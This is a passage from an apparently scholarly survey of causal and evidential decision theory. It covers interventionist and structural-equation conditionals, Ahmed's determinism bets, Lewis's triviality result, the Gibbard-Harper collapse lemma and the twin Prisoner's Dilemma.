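Philosophers can also disagree about which counterfactuals to use. Hedden relies on the standard English reading, and Skyrms on one he stipulates. If the standard reading sometimes allows things the agent can't influence to vary, the two approaches can lead to different advice. One way to rule this out is to define the conditional by causal structure from the start.

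### Setting the act and leaving its causes alone

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method begins with the difference between seeing and doing. His example in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl 2013) is wet ground during a drought. Someone who finds the ground wet learns something about the cause, perhaps that it rained, but someone who has just watered it learns nothing about rain. Pearl holds that the same difference separates conditioning from imaging, and indicative conditionals from subjunctive ones.

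He represents causal knowledge as a network of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. To represent an act, he adds an arrow from a new "do" variable to the variable that the agent sets. That variable depends on its usual causes unless she sets it, in which case it takes the value she chooses, whatever those causes are. The act can then change only that variable and the variables it influences, directly or indirectly.

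"If it is cloudy you ought to take an umbrella" combines seeing and doing. The agent sees clouds, so she should treat rain as a serious possibility. She then supposes that she takes an umbrella. Taking it wouldn't change the clouds or the chance of rain, but it would remove the risk of being in the rain without one. The sentence is good advice because taking the umbrella improves her prospects, given that she has seen clouds.

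In Newcomb's problem, we can suppose that the agent's earlier state of mind influences both the prediction and her choice. When she sets her choice to "one box", that state of mind no longer determines her choice, but it still determines the prediction. The contents of the box therefore stay the same, and she should take both boxes. When the woman who is afraid of heights considers walking to the cliff edge, her fear also stays the same, and the model leaves out whatever would overcome it.

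Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations to give such diagrams an exact meaning. Each equation specifies how one variable depends on its direct causes and on a random term that stands for everything else. In his version of the smoking case, smoking may itself cause cancer:

- The gene depends only on its random term.
- Smoking depends on the gene and a random term.
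- Cancer depends on the gene, smoking and a random term.
- Utility depends on smoking, cancer and a random term.

A complete set of values for the random terms represents one agent. To find out what would happen if she smoked, we delete the equation for smoking, set smoking to "yes" wherever it appears in the other equations, and recalculate. Her gene stays the same because smoking doesn't appear in its equation. If she already smokes, nothing changes, as centering requires.

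On Sjölander's definitions, an agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest average utility among people who in fact do it. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act that would have the highest average utility if everyone did it. Both agents use their own models of these averages. Sjölander proposes a third rule, "personal decision theory", under which the agent chooses the act with the highest estimated utility for herself. Suppose smoking harms most people, but one woman knows that it would only give her pleasure. Under the personal rule, she should smoke, even if universal smoking would make people worse off on average. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, this rule gives the best results when a whole population follows it.

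The personal theory departs less from causal decision theory than its name suggests, because the credences in Gibbard and Harper's formula can already reflect what the agent knows about herself. Many causal decision theorists would probably say they had held the personal theory all along.

Structural equations make a conditional precise, but they still have to be the right equations. Gallow points out that one can easily write a model on which Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election if Gallow hadn't cut his toenails that day. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, which includes the agent's decision procedure, supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Anyone defending an interventionist conditional therefore has to say what makes a causal model correct, which is particularly hard if the past determines what people do.

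### If the past determines the choice

Suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the initial conditions of the universe and the laws together settle everything that happens. Gallow lists three claims about an agent who could have chosen differently:

1. If she had, the actual laws would still have held.
2. If she had, the initial conditions would have been the same.
3. If she had, something would have been different.

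Each claim sounds right, and the third is hard to deny, since at least her choice would have been different. But the same initial conditions and laws would have led to the same choice. So the three claims conflict if we may combine the first two under a single supposition.

Lewis gave up the first claim and allowed a small violation of the laws shortly before the choice. Others, including Jonathan Bennett and Cian Dorr, give up the second and hold that the distant past would have differed microscopically, with no visible effect until about the time of the choice. It doesn't matter who is right for ordinary decisions, because nothing people care about depends on whether one neuron fires or on the exact positions of particles long ago, but Ahmed designed his bets so that it does matter.

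### Suzie's two bets

In Ahmed's story, Suzie must choose one of two bets on a proposition P. P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was such that, given the actual laws of nature, she now takes Bet 2. Suzie knows what P is, and she believes both that determinism is true and that she is free to take either bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
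| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie can't influence the state of the world ten million years ago. If *p* is her credence in P, and she holds the past fixed, Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more, whatever *p* is. But she knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Causal decision theory seems to recommend a bet she is sure to lose over one she is sure to win.

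One might object to including the $10 win and the $10 loss in the table, since neither can happen. Ahmed answers that a causal decision theorist has to count them. Before Suzie decides, she thinks P may be true, so if the past is held fixed, she must think that she might win $10 if she took Bet 1.

The payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so a determined two-boxer could recommend Bet 1. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that it must be the right choice on their theory. He also argues that nobody sensible believes in the predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people believe their choices are both free and determined. And he thinks Bet 1 amounts to a bet that the laws of nature will fail, because Suzie can win it only if she does something that the past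 and the laws ruled out.

A causal decision theorist might reply that someone whose choice is determined isn't free and needs no advice. Ahmed therefore offers a version in which the laws only make some acts more likely. Let Q be another proposition about the distant past. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and otherwise loses $1, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and otherwise loses $3. Suppose Q is 20 percent likely given that Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80 percent likely given that she takes Bet 2. People who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 win 20 cents, but causal decision theory still favors Bet 1 by $2. This version is a much weaker objection to the theory because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem with small stakes, and two-boxers already accept that they will win less on average in such problems.

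### A true conditional that gives no reason

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's conditionals. On their view, if P is true, it is also true that Suzie would win $10 if she took Bet 1, but this gives her no reason to take the bet. She knows she could win the $10 only if something violated the actual laws, and acting in the hope of such a violation would be wishful.

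Their "Selective Causal Decision Theory" adds two steps before the usual calculation. For each act, the agent sets aside any hypothesis under which the act would violate a law, then rescales her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1. When Suzie evaluates Bet 1, she sets P aside, which leaves a loss of $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she sets aside the possibility that P is false, which leaves a gain of $1, so she should take Bet 2.

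They give another example in which the usual calculation is off by much more. Simone is 99 percent confident of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. The usual calculation puts the bet's value at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. On the selective theory it is worth −$10, because losing $10 is the only result she could get from betting without a violation of the laws.

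On this theory, determinists can still deliberate normally. They believe that all but one of their options would violate a law, but they usually don't know which ones, so they set nothing aside. In Newcomb's problem, none of the agent's hypotheses about the box would make either choice unlawful, and she takes both boxes.

Sobel and Joyce say that someone in Suzie's position faces no genuine decision. Joyce's version applies only when the agent describes the possible states of the world in a way that already settles what she does. He thinks she is then trying to find out what she will do rather than choosing. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which the past rules out only one of an agent's three options. The first pays $100 if a certain hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, but if the hypothesis is true, the laws prevent her from taking it. The other two pay $10 each whenever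 the laws allow her to take them. She has a real choice whether or not the hypothesis is true, and it would be absurd to take the first option, however confident she is that the hypothesis is true. This seems a good reason to give advice in such cases.

The selective theory has trouble when the agent is slightly less than certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99 percent sure that P would determine her to take Bet 2, and only 99 percent sure that its falsehood would determine her to take Bet 1. If she may set aside only outcomes she is certain would violate a law, every outcome counts again, and her slight doubt switches the theory's advice from Bet 2 to Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a cutoff, and any figure looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open. They also deny that they have adopted evidential decision theory, because Suzie sets outcomes aside based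 on what she thinks the laws allow, not on what her act would indicate. The theories differ in principle, but both value Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1.

Boris Kment, whom Gallow counts among the philosophers who hold the distant past fixed and let a law fail, also changes how the agent evaluates her acts. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), he proposes weights that depend on whether she thinks facts she can't affect determine what she does. Her view on this helps settle whether she should follow evidential or causal decision theory, and he argues that the account gives the right answer both in Newcomb's problem and in Ahmed's cases. A possible worry is that the account might turn determinists into one-boxers, as Cantwell's indicatives did, because determinists think such facts determine every choice, including the choice of boxes.

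### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow uses two simpler bets, adapted from Ahmed's, to argue that both standard answers about determinism are open to objection. In the first, the agent is certain that nothing ever violates the laws. Bet *a* pays $10 if nothing does and $0 if something does, while bet *b* pays $1 if nothing does and $11 if something does. She should obviously take *a*. But suppose she accepts Lewis's conditional that a different choice would have involved a violation. Then *b* looks better whichever bet she takes, because if she takes *a*, she must think that *b* would have paid $11, and if she takes *b*, she must think that *a* would have paid nothing.

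The second pair of bets has the same payoffs but concerns the initial conditions, which she is certain she knows. It causes the same trouble for anyone who thinks the initial conditions would have been different.

Gallow therefore accepts both that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same. The agent should take *a* in both cases. But he rejects combining the two conditionals. On his theory, a causal counterfactual is true if a correct causal model makes it true, and the variables in a correct model must be able to vary independently. One correct model can include her choice and whether anything violates the laws, and another can include her choice and the initial conditions. No correct model can include all three, because the initial conditions and unviolated laws together fix the choice. So the theory does not settle whether the laws would have held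 and the initial conditions also stayed the same.

He has an independent reason to doubt that claims about control can be combined. Suppose someone could toss a coin but doesn't. She can't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails, since nothing she could do would guarantee either result. But she can control whether it fails to land either way, because she can leave it in her pocket.

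Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether an agent should take a bet that depends on the past and the laws together, and he thinks it is unclear what she should do. Schwarz finds this hard to accept. Under the theory, she should take a deal that pays her $1 if nothing violates the laws and loses her $1 otherwise, and she should take a similar deal on the initial conditions. It would be odd if she couldn't tell whether to take a single deal equivalent to both.

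Schwarz also constructs a case in which the theory seems to give the wrong answer. In this case, the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, 1 leads to a history in which a certain war took place and the agent doesn't bet that it never happened, while 0 leads to a history without the war, in which she does make that bet. The model has variables for the initial conditions, her bet, and whether the laws have this general form. These can vary independently, because the general form leaves the number open. If we set her bet to "yes" and keep the other two the same, the number must be 0. The theory then implies that if she had bet that the war never happened, it would never have happened.

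Gallow could exclude such artificial variables, and in his comments on Schwarz's post he allows that only reasonably natural ones may take part in causal influence. But his own solution relies on the variable "whether anything ever violates the laws", which isn't obviously natural either.

Suzie's original bet is also harder for Gallow than the simpler ones. P is a proposition about the distant past, given the actual laws. If the past would have been the same whichever bet she took, P would seem to have the same truth value, and Bet 1 is again worth $9 more.

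### When the past or the laws may vary

Hedden's third kind of case is a variant of Suzie's in which Q is the proposition that the initial conditions and the laws, whatever the laws are, entail that the agent takes bet A. If Q is true, A wins $1 and bet B wins $10. If Q is false, A loses $10 and B loses $1. She can't win with B even if something violates the actual laws, since it is impossible for her to take B when Q is true.

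Hedden argues that causal decision theory favors B, because the agent cannot influence the past or the laws, and B pays more in each case. He thinks the counterfactuals favor A, whether it is the past or the laws that would have been different. Either way, if she took A, the initial conditions and laws of that world would entail that she did.

Gallow replies that both theories recommend A if the past would have been different, since the agent would win $1 with A and lose $1 with B. If instead our laws would have been violated, as Lewis thought, her payoff from A depends on what the laws would be in a world where she takes A after a small violation of ours. Hedden thinks they would be our laws with an exception added, so they would still entail her choice. But Lewis counted only regularities as laws, and a single exception isn't a regularity. The laws of that world therefore wouldn't entail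 that she takes A, so Q would be false and she would lose $10.

On Lewis's view, the advice therefore depends on what she expects to do. If *p* is her credence that she will take A, then A is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10, and B is worth −1. She should take A only if *p* is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals. The disagreement here is about what would have been different, so calling the theory "counterfactual" instead of "causal" doesn't affect it.

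According to Gallow, McNamara holds that causal counterfactuals needn't hold either the initial conditions or the laws fixed in decisions like this. McNamara accepts that the agent would win $1 if she took A and lose $1 if she took B, so she should take A whatever she expects to do. Most people want this answer, but it is awkward for anyone who says that practical conditionals hold fixed everything the agent doesn't influence. If those two conditionals are causal in that sense, her choice influences the initial conditions or the laws. Ahmed considers a theory with a similar consequence, which says that causes are whatever a free agent can use to control their effects. The theory would keep causal decision theory from recommending Bet 1 to Suzie, but only by implying that if determinism is true, everything people do influences the distant past. He doubts that a theory with that consequence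 is still about causation.

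## Whether its probability differs from conditional probability

Two-boxers need the probability of "if I took one box, the million would be there" to be lower than the conditional probability of the million given that they take one box. For an undecided agent who faces a 90 percent accurate predictor, the conditional probability is 0.9, while a causal decision theorist gives the "if" statement a probability of 0.5. If the two probabilities were always equal, Gibbard and Harper's formula would be equivalent to the evidential one and would recommend taking one box.

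### One thesis for indicatives and another for counterfactuals

For indicative conditionals, the two probabilities look obviously equal. Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, imagines a card drawn at random from a full deck and laid face down. One's confidence in "it's a spade if it's black" should be 1/2, since half of the black cards are spades, and one's confidence in "it's a diamond if it's an eight" should be 1/4. These values fit Stalnaker's thesis, which goes back to Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*. The thesis is that the probability of "if A, C" equals the conditional probability of C given A, whenever A has a probability above zero.

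Skyrms's thesis is the corresponding rule for counterfactuals. One's credence in A > C should equal one's expectation of the chance of C given A at a relevant time. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives the example of someone who decides not to flip a coin and thinks its chance of landing heads was equally likely to be 30 or 60 percent. Her credence in "if I had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads" should be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

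The two theses give different probabilities when the antecedent is evidence about a chance that it doesn't affect. Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, describes two coins, A and B, from the same factory. It is equally likely that both have a 90 percent chance of landing heads and that both have a 10 percent chance. If A lands heads, B is probably biased toward heads. The probability that B lands heads given that A does is therefore (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ 0.5 = 0.82. But how A lands doesn't affect B's chance of heads, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so B's expected chance is 0.5. Stalnaker's thesis gives 0.82 for the indicative "if A lands heads, B will", and Skyrms's thesis gives 0.5 for the counterfactual.

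Fusco uses bets to show when each figure matters. In a simplified version, a gambler receives $60 and must pay $100 if both coins land heads. If A doesn't show heads, she returns the $60 and the bet is off. If she flips A and it lands heads, she pays out $82 on average, so she loses $22. Suppose instead that she may put A down heads up. Doing so tells her nothing about the other coin, so she pays out $50 on average and gains $10. Two-boxers would compare the agent in Newcomb's problem to the gambler who puts the coin down. The comparison is imperfect because putting a coin down breaks its connection with the other coin, whereas a deliberate choice of one box is still good evidence about what the predictor did.

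Skyrms's thesis doesn't settle Newcomb's problem unless we specify which time's chances to use. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, consider two times. Just before the choice, the million is either there or not, so its chance is 1 or 0 whichever act the agent takes, and an undecided agent expects a chance of 0.5. Before the prediction, the chance of the million given that she takes one box was high, because the predictor was likely to foresee her choice. With these earlier chances, even a causal decision theorist's formula recommends taking one box. Elstein and Williams use the later time for decisions because they think an agent decides in light of the effects of her acts. The thesis itself gives a one-boxer who doubts this no reason to change her mind.

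### Lewis's triviality result

Lewis proved that Stalnaker's thesis can't hold for every rational person if "if A, C" expresses the same proposition for all of them. The proof also assumes that a rational person who conditions on something she learns is still rational. Take someone who thinks that A and C might both be true, and that A might be true without C.

1. Suppose she learns C. Given A, C is now certain, so by the thesis her credence in "if A, C" becomes 1.
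2. Suppose she learns not-C instead. Given A, C is now ruled out, so her credence in "if A, C" becomes 0.
3. Her present credence in the conditional is the average of these two figures, weighted by her credences in C and not-C. That is 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C), or just P(C).
4. By the thesis, her present credence in the conditional is also P(C given A). So P(C given A) = P(C).

The conclusion is false in nearly every case. If A is "the card is red" and C is "the card is a diamond", the probability of C given A is 1/2, and the probability of C is 1/4.

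The second step has a strange consequence. If ruling out C rules out the conditional, then learning the conditional makes one certain of C. In Schultheis's example, someone who learned that Milo is in a good mood if he's at a picnic would have to conclude that he is in a good mood, even though, for all they know, he is at home and miserable.

The result rules out the view that the truth conditions of conditionals guarantee their link to conditional probability, which Lewis, in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, called the "nicest explanation" of that link. It doesn't show that 1/2 is the wrong answer about the black card. Bacon reasonably asks anyone who thinks 1/2 is wrong to say what the right answer is.

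Schultheis proves that a similar problem arises for counterfactuals under Skyrms's thesis. Suppose someone knows that a coin was fair and that nobody flipped it. Under the thesis, her credence in "if someone had flipped it, it would have landed heads" is 0.5. If she learned that the conditional is true, her credence in it would become 1, and the thesis would require her to be certain that heads had a chance of 1. But she knows that the chance was one half. More generally, the thesis lets a person be unsure about a counterfactual only if she is certain that the conditional chance was either 0 or 1.

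### Two ways of living with the result

The third step of Lewis's proof splits the conditional's probability into a part where C is true and a part where it isn't. That makes sense only if the conditional is a proposition that can be true together with C. Dorothy Edgington denies that it is such a proposition. As Hájek (2014) explains, she accepts that an indicative conditional's probability equals the conditional probability, but she doesn't take this to be the probability that the conditional is true, because she thinks it has no truth value. For her, being 90 percent confident of a conditional means being 90 percent confident of its consequent while supposing its antecedent. She wants to treat counterfactuals in a parallel way.

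This causes little trouble in a formula that needs only a number for each act and outcome, but it causes more when an agent joins conditionals together. The couple deciding how to get to their concert may want to say, "If we take a cab, we'll be on time, and if we don't, we'll be late." On a related view, a conditional has a truth value only when its antecedent is true. Schwarz objects that the couple's sentence could then never be true, since one of its antecedents has to be false. A defender could count "and" sentences as true when one half is true and the other has no truth value. But then "two is two, and if we take a cab, we'll be on time" is true whenever the couple doesn't take a cab, just as it would be if the "if" were a material conditional.

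Bacon holds that conditionals have truth values but denies that a conditional expresses the same proposition for everyone. On his account, the proposition someone asserts with "if A, C" depends on the evidence relevant in the conversation, which is usually the speaker's own. Stalnaker's thesis then holds for a person's credence in the proposition that "if A, C" expresses given her own evidence. When she learns C, her evidence changes, and the thesis applies to a different proposition. The third step of Lewis's proof fails because it requires the two propositions to be the same.

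In Bacon's example, Alice and Bob know there was a small chance, say 10 percent, that someone flipped a fair coin today. They also know that Alice will hear about it if the coin landed tails, and otherwise will hear nothing. Suppose that Alice, having heard nothing, says, "If someone flipped it, it landed heads." She is right, because she can exclude tails. Before he hears from her, Bob can be 95 percent confident that this sentence would be true if she said it, because it would be false only if someone flipped the coin and it landed tails. Yet Bob's own credence that it landed heads if someone flipped it is 50 percent. If both figures are right, they are the probabilities of two different propositions that the same words can express.

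Bacon proves that this version of the thesis is consistent with a semantics based on selection functions, but the selected world can no longer be the closest one. A theorem of Stalnaker's, presented in Dorr (2024), suggests why. It concerns one person at one time, with no learning, and shows that Stalnaker's thesis fails in the logic C2 when extended to conditionals that contain other conditionals. The theorem relies on reciprocity, which a ranking of worlds by closeness guarantees. Bacon explains selection by probability rather than closeness.

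Schultheis treats counterfactuals in the same spirit. If a person knows the chances, her credence in A > C should be the chance of C given A and whatever information she is holding fixed. Schultheis doesn't offer a new theory of what people hold fixed, but suggests Edgington's, which includes the history before the antecedent and any later facts that are causally independent of it. In Newcomb's problem, this holds the contents of the box fixed, so an undecided agent gets the two-boxer's figure of 0.5. (Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, replaces conditional chance with the chance of C under the counterfactual supposition of A, and argues that philosophers have confused the two.)

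### What happens when the agent learns her own choice

Centering connects the probability of a conditional with the conditional probability. When A is true, A > S has the same truth value as S, so "A and (A > S)" is true in exactly the worlds where "A and S" is true. Therefore:

P(A > S given A) = P(A and (A > S)) ÷ P(A) = P(A and S) ÷ P(A) = P(S given A)

Any difference between the probability of A > S and the probability of S given A must therefore come from the worlds where the agent doesn't do A.

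In Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent who holds the contents of the box fixed has a credence of 0.5 in "if I took one box, the million would be there". Worlds where she takes one box contribute 0.45 of this, and worlds where she takes both contribute 0.05. If she learns that she takes one box, she discards the worlds where she takes both, and her credence rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If she learns that she takes both, it falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. The same figures apply to "if I took both boxes, the million would be there", because the box's contents don't depend on which supposition she makes.

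| What she has learned | Credence that the million would be there if she took one box | Credence that the million would be there if she took both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She takes one box | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She takes both boxes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Egan, who devised the story about Paul and the button, thinks an agent should use the credences she will have after acting. In another of his cases, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She would like to hit him but would rather not shoot than miss. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and also ruins their aim. Mary doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and is confident that if she shot, she would hit. But if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would expect to miss. Egan says she shouldn't shoot, and that she should weight outcomes by P(A > S given A), because this is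 the credence she will have in A > S when she knows more.

Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, points out that Egan's weights are the evidential ones. By the derivation above, P(A > S given A) is P(S given A), so Egan's formula gives every act the same value as evidential decision theory. Egan agreed with causal decision theorists about Newcomb's problem, but his formula favors one-boxing, which it values at $900,000 (second row of the table), over two-boxing, which it values at $101,000 (third row).

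Gibbard and Harper had proved the central result. They assumed that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability and that conditionals obey modus ponens and conditional excluded middle. From the two assumptions about conditionals they derived centering, the principle that if A is true, S and A > S have the same truth value. Fusco notes that the proof uses those two assumptions only to get centering, so rejecting conditional excluded middle doesn't block it. The result also holds for Lewis's version, which uses counterfactuals about chance, because if the agent does A, the chances that would obtain if she did A are the actual ones. Applying the result to what she will believe after acting also requires assuming that she will know what she has done and that she learns by conditioning.

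A causal theorist can accept the lemma without following Egan's advice. Fusco mentions this reply, on which the appeal to future credences is really the evidential argument. The table supports it. In every row, the million is equally likely under both suppositions, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. One-boxing does better only when we compare agents in different rows, who have learned different things. Two-boxers already rejected that comparison, and the lemma gives them no new reason to accept it. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco gives the example of a Rolex. Learning that you own one is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

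On this reply, the causal theorist must still say that Mary ought to shoot, given her initial credences. Fusco adopts a version of causal decision theory from Skyrms in which an agent's credences about her own acts can change as she deliberates. For example, in Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus case, a traveler knows that Death has written in an appointment book whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, and that the book is almost always right. The more she leans toward either city, the more confident she becomes that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. Similarly, the more Mary is inclined to shoot, the less she expects to hit. Her evidence about herself then counts against shooting without any change to the formula, though it may leave her undecided rather than establish that she shouldn't shoot. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead however the agent's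 credences change.

Fusco prefers a more radical reply, which denies that agents should always learn by conditioning. For example, someone who accepts "it might be raining" should end up giving rain some credence, but no proposition has that effect on everyone who conditions on it. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chance also follow their own rule. After an agent does A, her credence in S should equal the chance she previously expected S to have if she did A. This rule blocks the collapse but seems to fail in Newcomb's problem. Before choosing, the agent expects there to be a 50 percent chance of the million if she takes one box. The rule would therefore leave her only 50 percent confident of finding it after she takes one box, although 90 percent of people who take one box find it. The simpler reply lets her be 90 percent confident and still think she would have got $1,000 more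 by taking both boxes.

### Whether a choice needs a conditional at all

Bacon also argues that decision theory needs selected worlds. An expected value is an average over the values a quantity might have, as expected rainfall is an average over possible amounts of rain. In a decision, the quantity should be the option's actual value, which is roughly how much good the agent would get by taking it. The actual world determines this value if she takes the option. Otherwise another world must determine it, and a selection function supplies that world. With the contents of the box held fixed, taking one box has an actual value of $1,000,000 in the worlds where the million is there and $0 in the others, and an undecided agent's average is $500,000.

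According to Bacon, no quantity plays this role in evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem can show why. The quantity would have to be how much taking one box is worth at a world where the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. If someone divides her credence between this world and one where she takes one box and finds the million, the evidential value of taking one box is $1,000,000 however she divides it, so the quantity must be $1,000,000. But if someone divides her credence between the same world and one where she takes one box and finds nothing, the evidential value is $0, so the quantity must also be $0, which is a contradiction.

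An evidential decision theorist can reply that she is estimating how well things go, on average, in the worlds where she takes an option, not what it would yield in the worlds where she declines it. Each world where she takes it has a value, so the argument identifies a difference between the theories without showing that hers is defective. Bacon's notion also requires each option to have a determinate outcome, and Lewis and Joyce doubted that every option has one.

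Elstein and Williams think that decision theory should rely on supposition and that conditionals only report the results of supposing. They distinguish counterfactual from indicative supposition, as in the Oswald pair. The formula in their version of causal decision theory contains no conditional. The agent supposes each act counterfactually and weights each outcome by her credence in it under that supposition, which should match the conditional chance she expects.

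They support this with a story in which the devil offers someone a game. If she declines, nothing changes. If she plays, the devil flips a fair coin a great many times, and she wins a small prize unless every flip lands heads, in which case she goes to hell. Whether she should play depends on the number of flips and how bad hell is. But people usually assume that freak outcomes would not happen. They accept "if I dropped this glass, it would break", even though physics allows a tiny chance that it would pass through the floor. Lewis made such conditionals true by treating worlds with freak events as remote. On that theory, if she doesn't play, it is also true that the coin would not have landed heads every time had she played. If she is certain that she won't play, Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives hell no weight, and by that formula she should play however terrible hell is. If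 she is 1 percent confident that she will play, hell gets at most a hundredth of the weight it should have.

Elstein and Williams acknowledge that this argument depends on a particular theory of counterfactuals. A theory that selects worlds in proportion to their chances would give hell its full weight. In *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, Skyrms (2013) compares selection functions with conditional probability in simple cases involving chance and concludes that they are two ways of calculating the same quantity. In those cases, what anyone should do is the same whether we use conditionals or supposition.

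People still explain their choices with conditionals, as when someone says she ran at a wall because she thought that if she tried to jump over the building, she would clear it. Elstein and Williams can't say that her credence in the conditional always equals the expected conditional chance, because the triviality results apply to that claim too. They offer two main responses. Counterfactuals may have no truth values and simply express what the speaker concludes under a supposition. Alternatively, people may treat the two probabilities as equal even though they aren't, and this shared habit may be enough for a conditional to convey what the speaker means. On either account, an agent who never thought in conditionals could choose perfectly well, but she would find it hard to explain her reasons to other people or examine them herself.

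## Whether to be sure what another agent would do when her choice is settled

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann has to ask what her twin, Beth, would do if Ann cooperated and what Beth would do if Ann defected. Suppose Beth chose an hour ago. Her choice is naturally called "settled", but that word has several meanings, and they don't all support the same conditionals.

### Three meanings of "settled"

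Beth's choice may be settled because it is already a fact. It may be settled by Ann, if something Ann does causes it. Or earlier causes may have settled it, if the laws of nature and the state of the world beforehand left Beth only one possible choice. The story tells us that Beth has chosen and that Ann doesn't cause her choice. It doesn't tell us whether earlier causes determined it. (Whether earlier causes determine Ann's own act, as they do in Ahmed's story about Suzie, is a separate matter.)

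Ann can be certain of a fact that she didn't cause and that nothing determined in advance. Suppose someone tosses a coin, nothing determines in advance how it will land, and Ann sees it come up heads. She can be sure that it landed heads, and that it would still have landed heads if she had ordered tea instead of coffee afterwards. Similarly, if Ann had watched Beth cooperate, she could be sure that Beth cooperated, however free Beth's choice was.

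It seems just as clear that Beth would still have cooperated if Ann had then defected, but this is a further claim. Ann can know what Beth did without knowing what Beth would have done if Ann had chosen differently.

### The premise that the dominance argument needs

The usual argument for defecting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents it, is that one does better by defecting whatever the other player does. This argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so it requires no probabilities.

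We can restate the argument using practical conditionals. Suppose Beth cooperated. According to the payoff table, Ann gets $1,001,000 if she defects and Beth cooperates. To conclude that Ann would get $1,001,000 if she defected, we also need the conditional "if Ann defected, Beth would still have cooperated".

In Stalnaker's logic, "Beth cooperated" does not entail "if Ann had defected, Beth would still have cooperated". A counterexample needs only two worlds, one where both twins cooperate and one where both defect. Let the selection function return the current world if the supposition is true there, and the other world if it is true only there. This function meets all of Stalnaker's conditions. In the world where both cooperate, Beth cooperated, but if Ann had defected, Beth would have defected too.

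By centering, if both twins cooperate, it is true that Beth would have cooperated if Ann did. But the argument compares Ann's actual act with one she doesn't perform, and centering doesn't settle what Beth would have done in that case. The argument is valid once we add the missing premise of independence, that Beth would still have made the choice she actually made if Ann had chosen differently. Gibbard and Harper made this premise part of their definition of causal independence, and Bonanno's assumption I plays a similar role for material conditionals.

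Someone who uses a backtracking reading can reject the premise and still agree that Ann has no influence on Beth, although the premise is hard to resist when the two sit in separate rooms and one has already chosen. The causal facts support the dominance argument only if practical conditionals hold fixed whatever the agent doesn't influence, which is the point in dispute. In *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, Beckmann (2005) argues more generally that a game's solutions can depend on whether the formal framework distinguishes indicative from subjunctive conditionals.

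### A twin who is certain to match

Suppose Ann is certain that she and Beth will make the same choice, but hasn't decided what to do. Her credence is 0.6 that both will cooperate and 0.4 that both will defect. The next table shows when two counterfactuals are true if we hold Beth's act fixed.

| What happens | Ann's credence | "If Ann cooperated, Beth would have cooperated" | "If Ann defected, Beth would have defected" |
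|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | True | False |
| Both defect | 0.4 | False | True |
| Credence in the conditional | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The corresponding material conditionals are true in both rows, so Ann is certain of them. The conditional probabilities are also 1, because Beth certainly cooperates given that Ann cooperates, and certainly defects given that Ann defects. Only the counterfactuals are uncertain, because Ann doesn't know what Beth did. If she found out that Beth cooperated, her credences in them would become 1 and 0.

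With Beth's act held fixed, cooperating is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000. Defecting is worth 0.6 × $1,001,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $601,000, which is the usual $1,000 more.

Suppose Ann is instead certain of both counterfactuals. Since she gives a credence of 0.6 to the case where both cooperate, it must be true even in that case that Beth would have defected if Ann had. So Ann can be sure of both counterfactuals only if she lets Beth's act vary with her own. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

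Once Ann has decided to cooperate, she is certain that Beth cooperated too, because they always match. If she holds Beth's act fixed, she is also certain that she would have got $1,001,000 by defecting, whereas if she lets it vary, she is certain that she would have got only $1,000. People who hold Beth's act fixed are therefore just as sure about Beth as people who let it vary, but they are sure of a different conditional.

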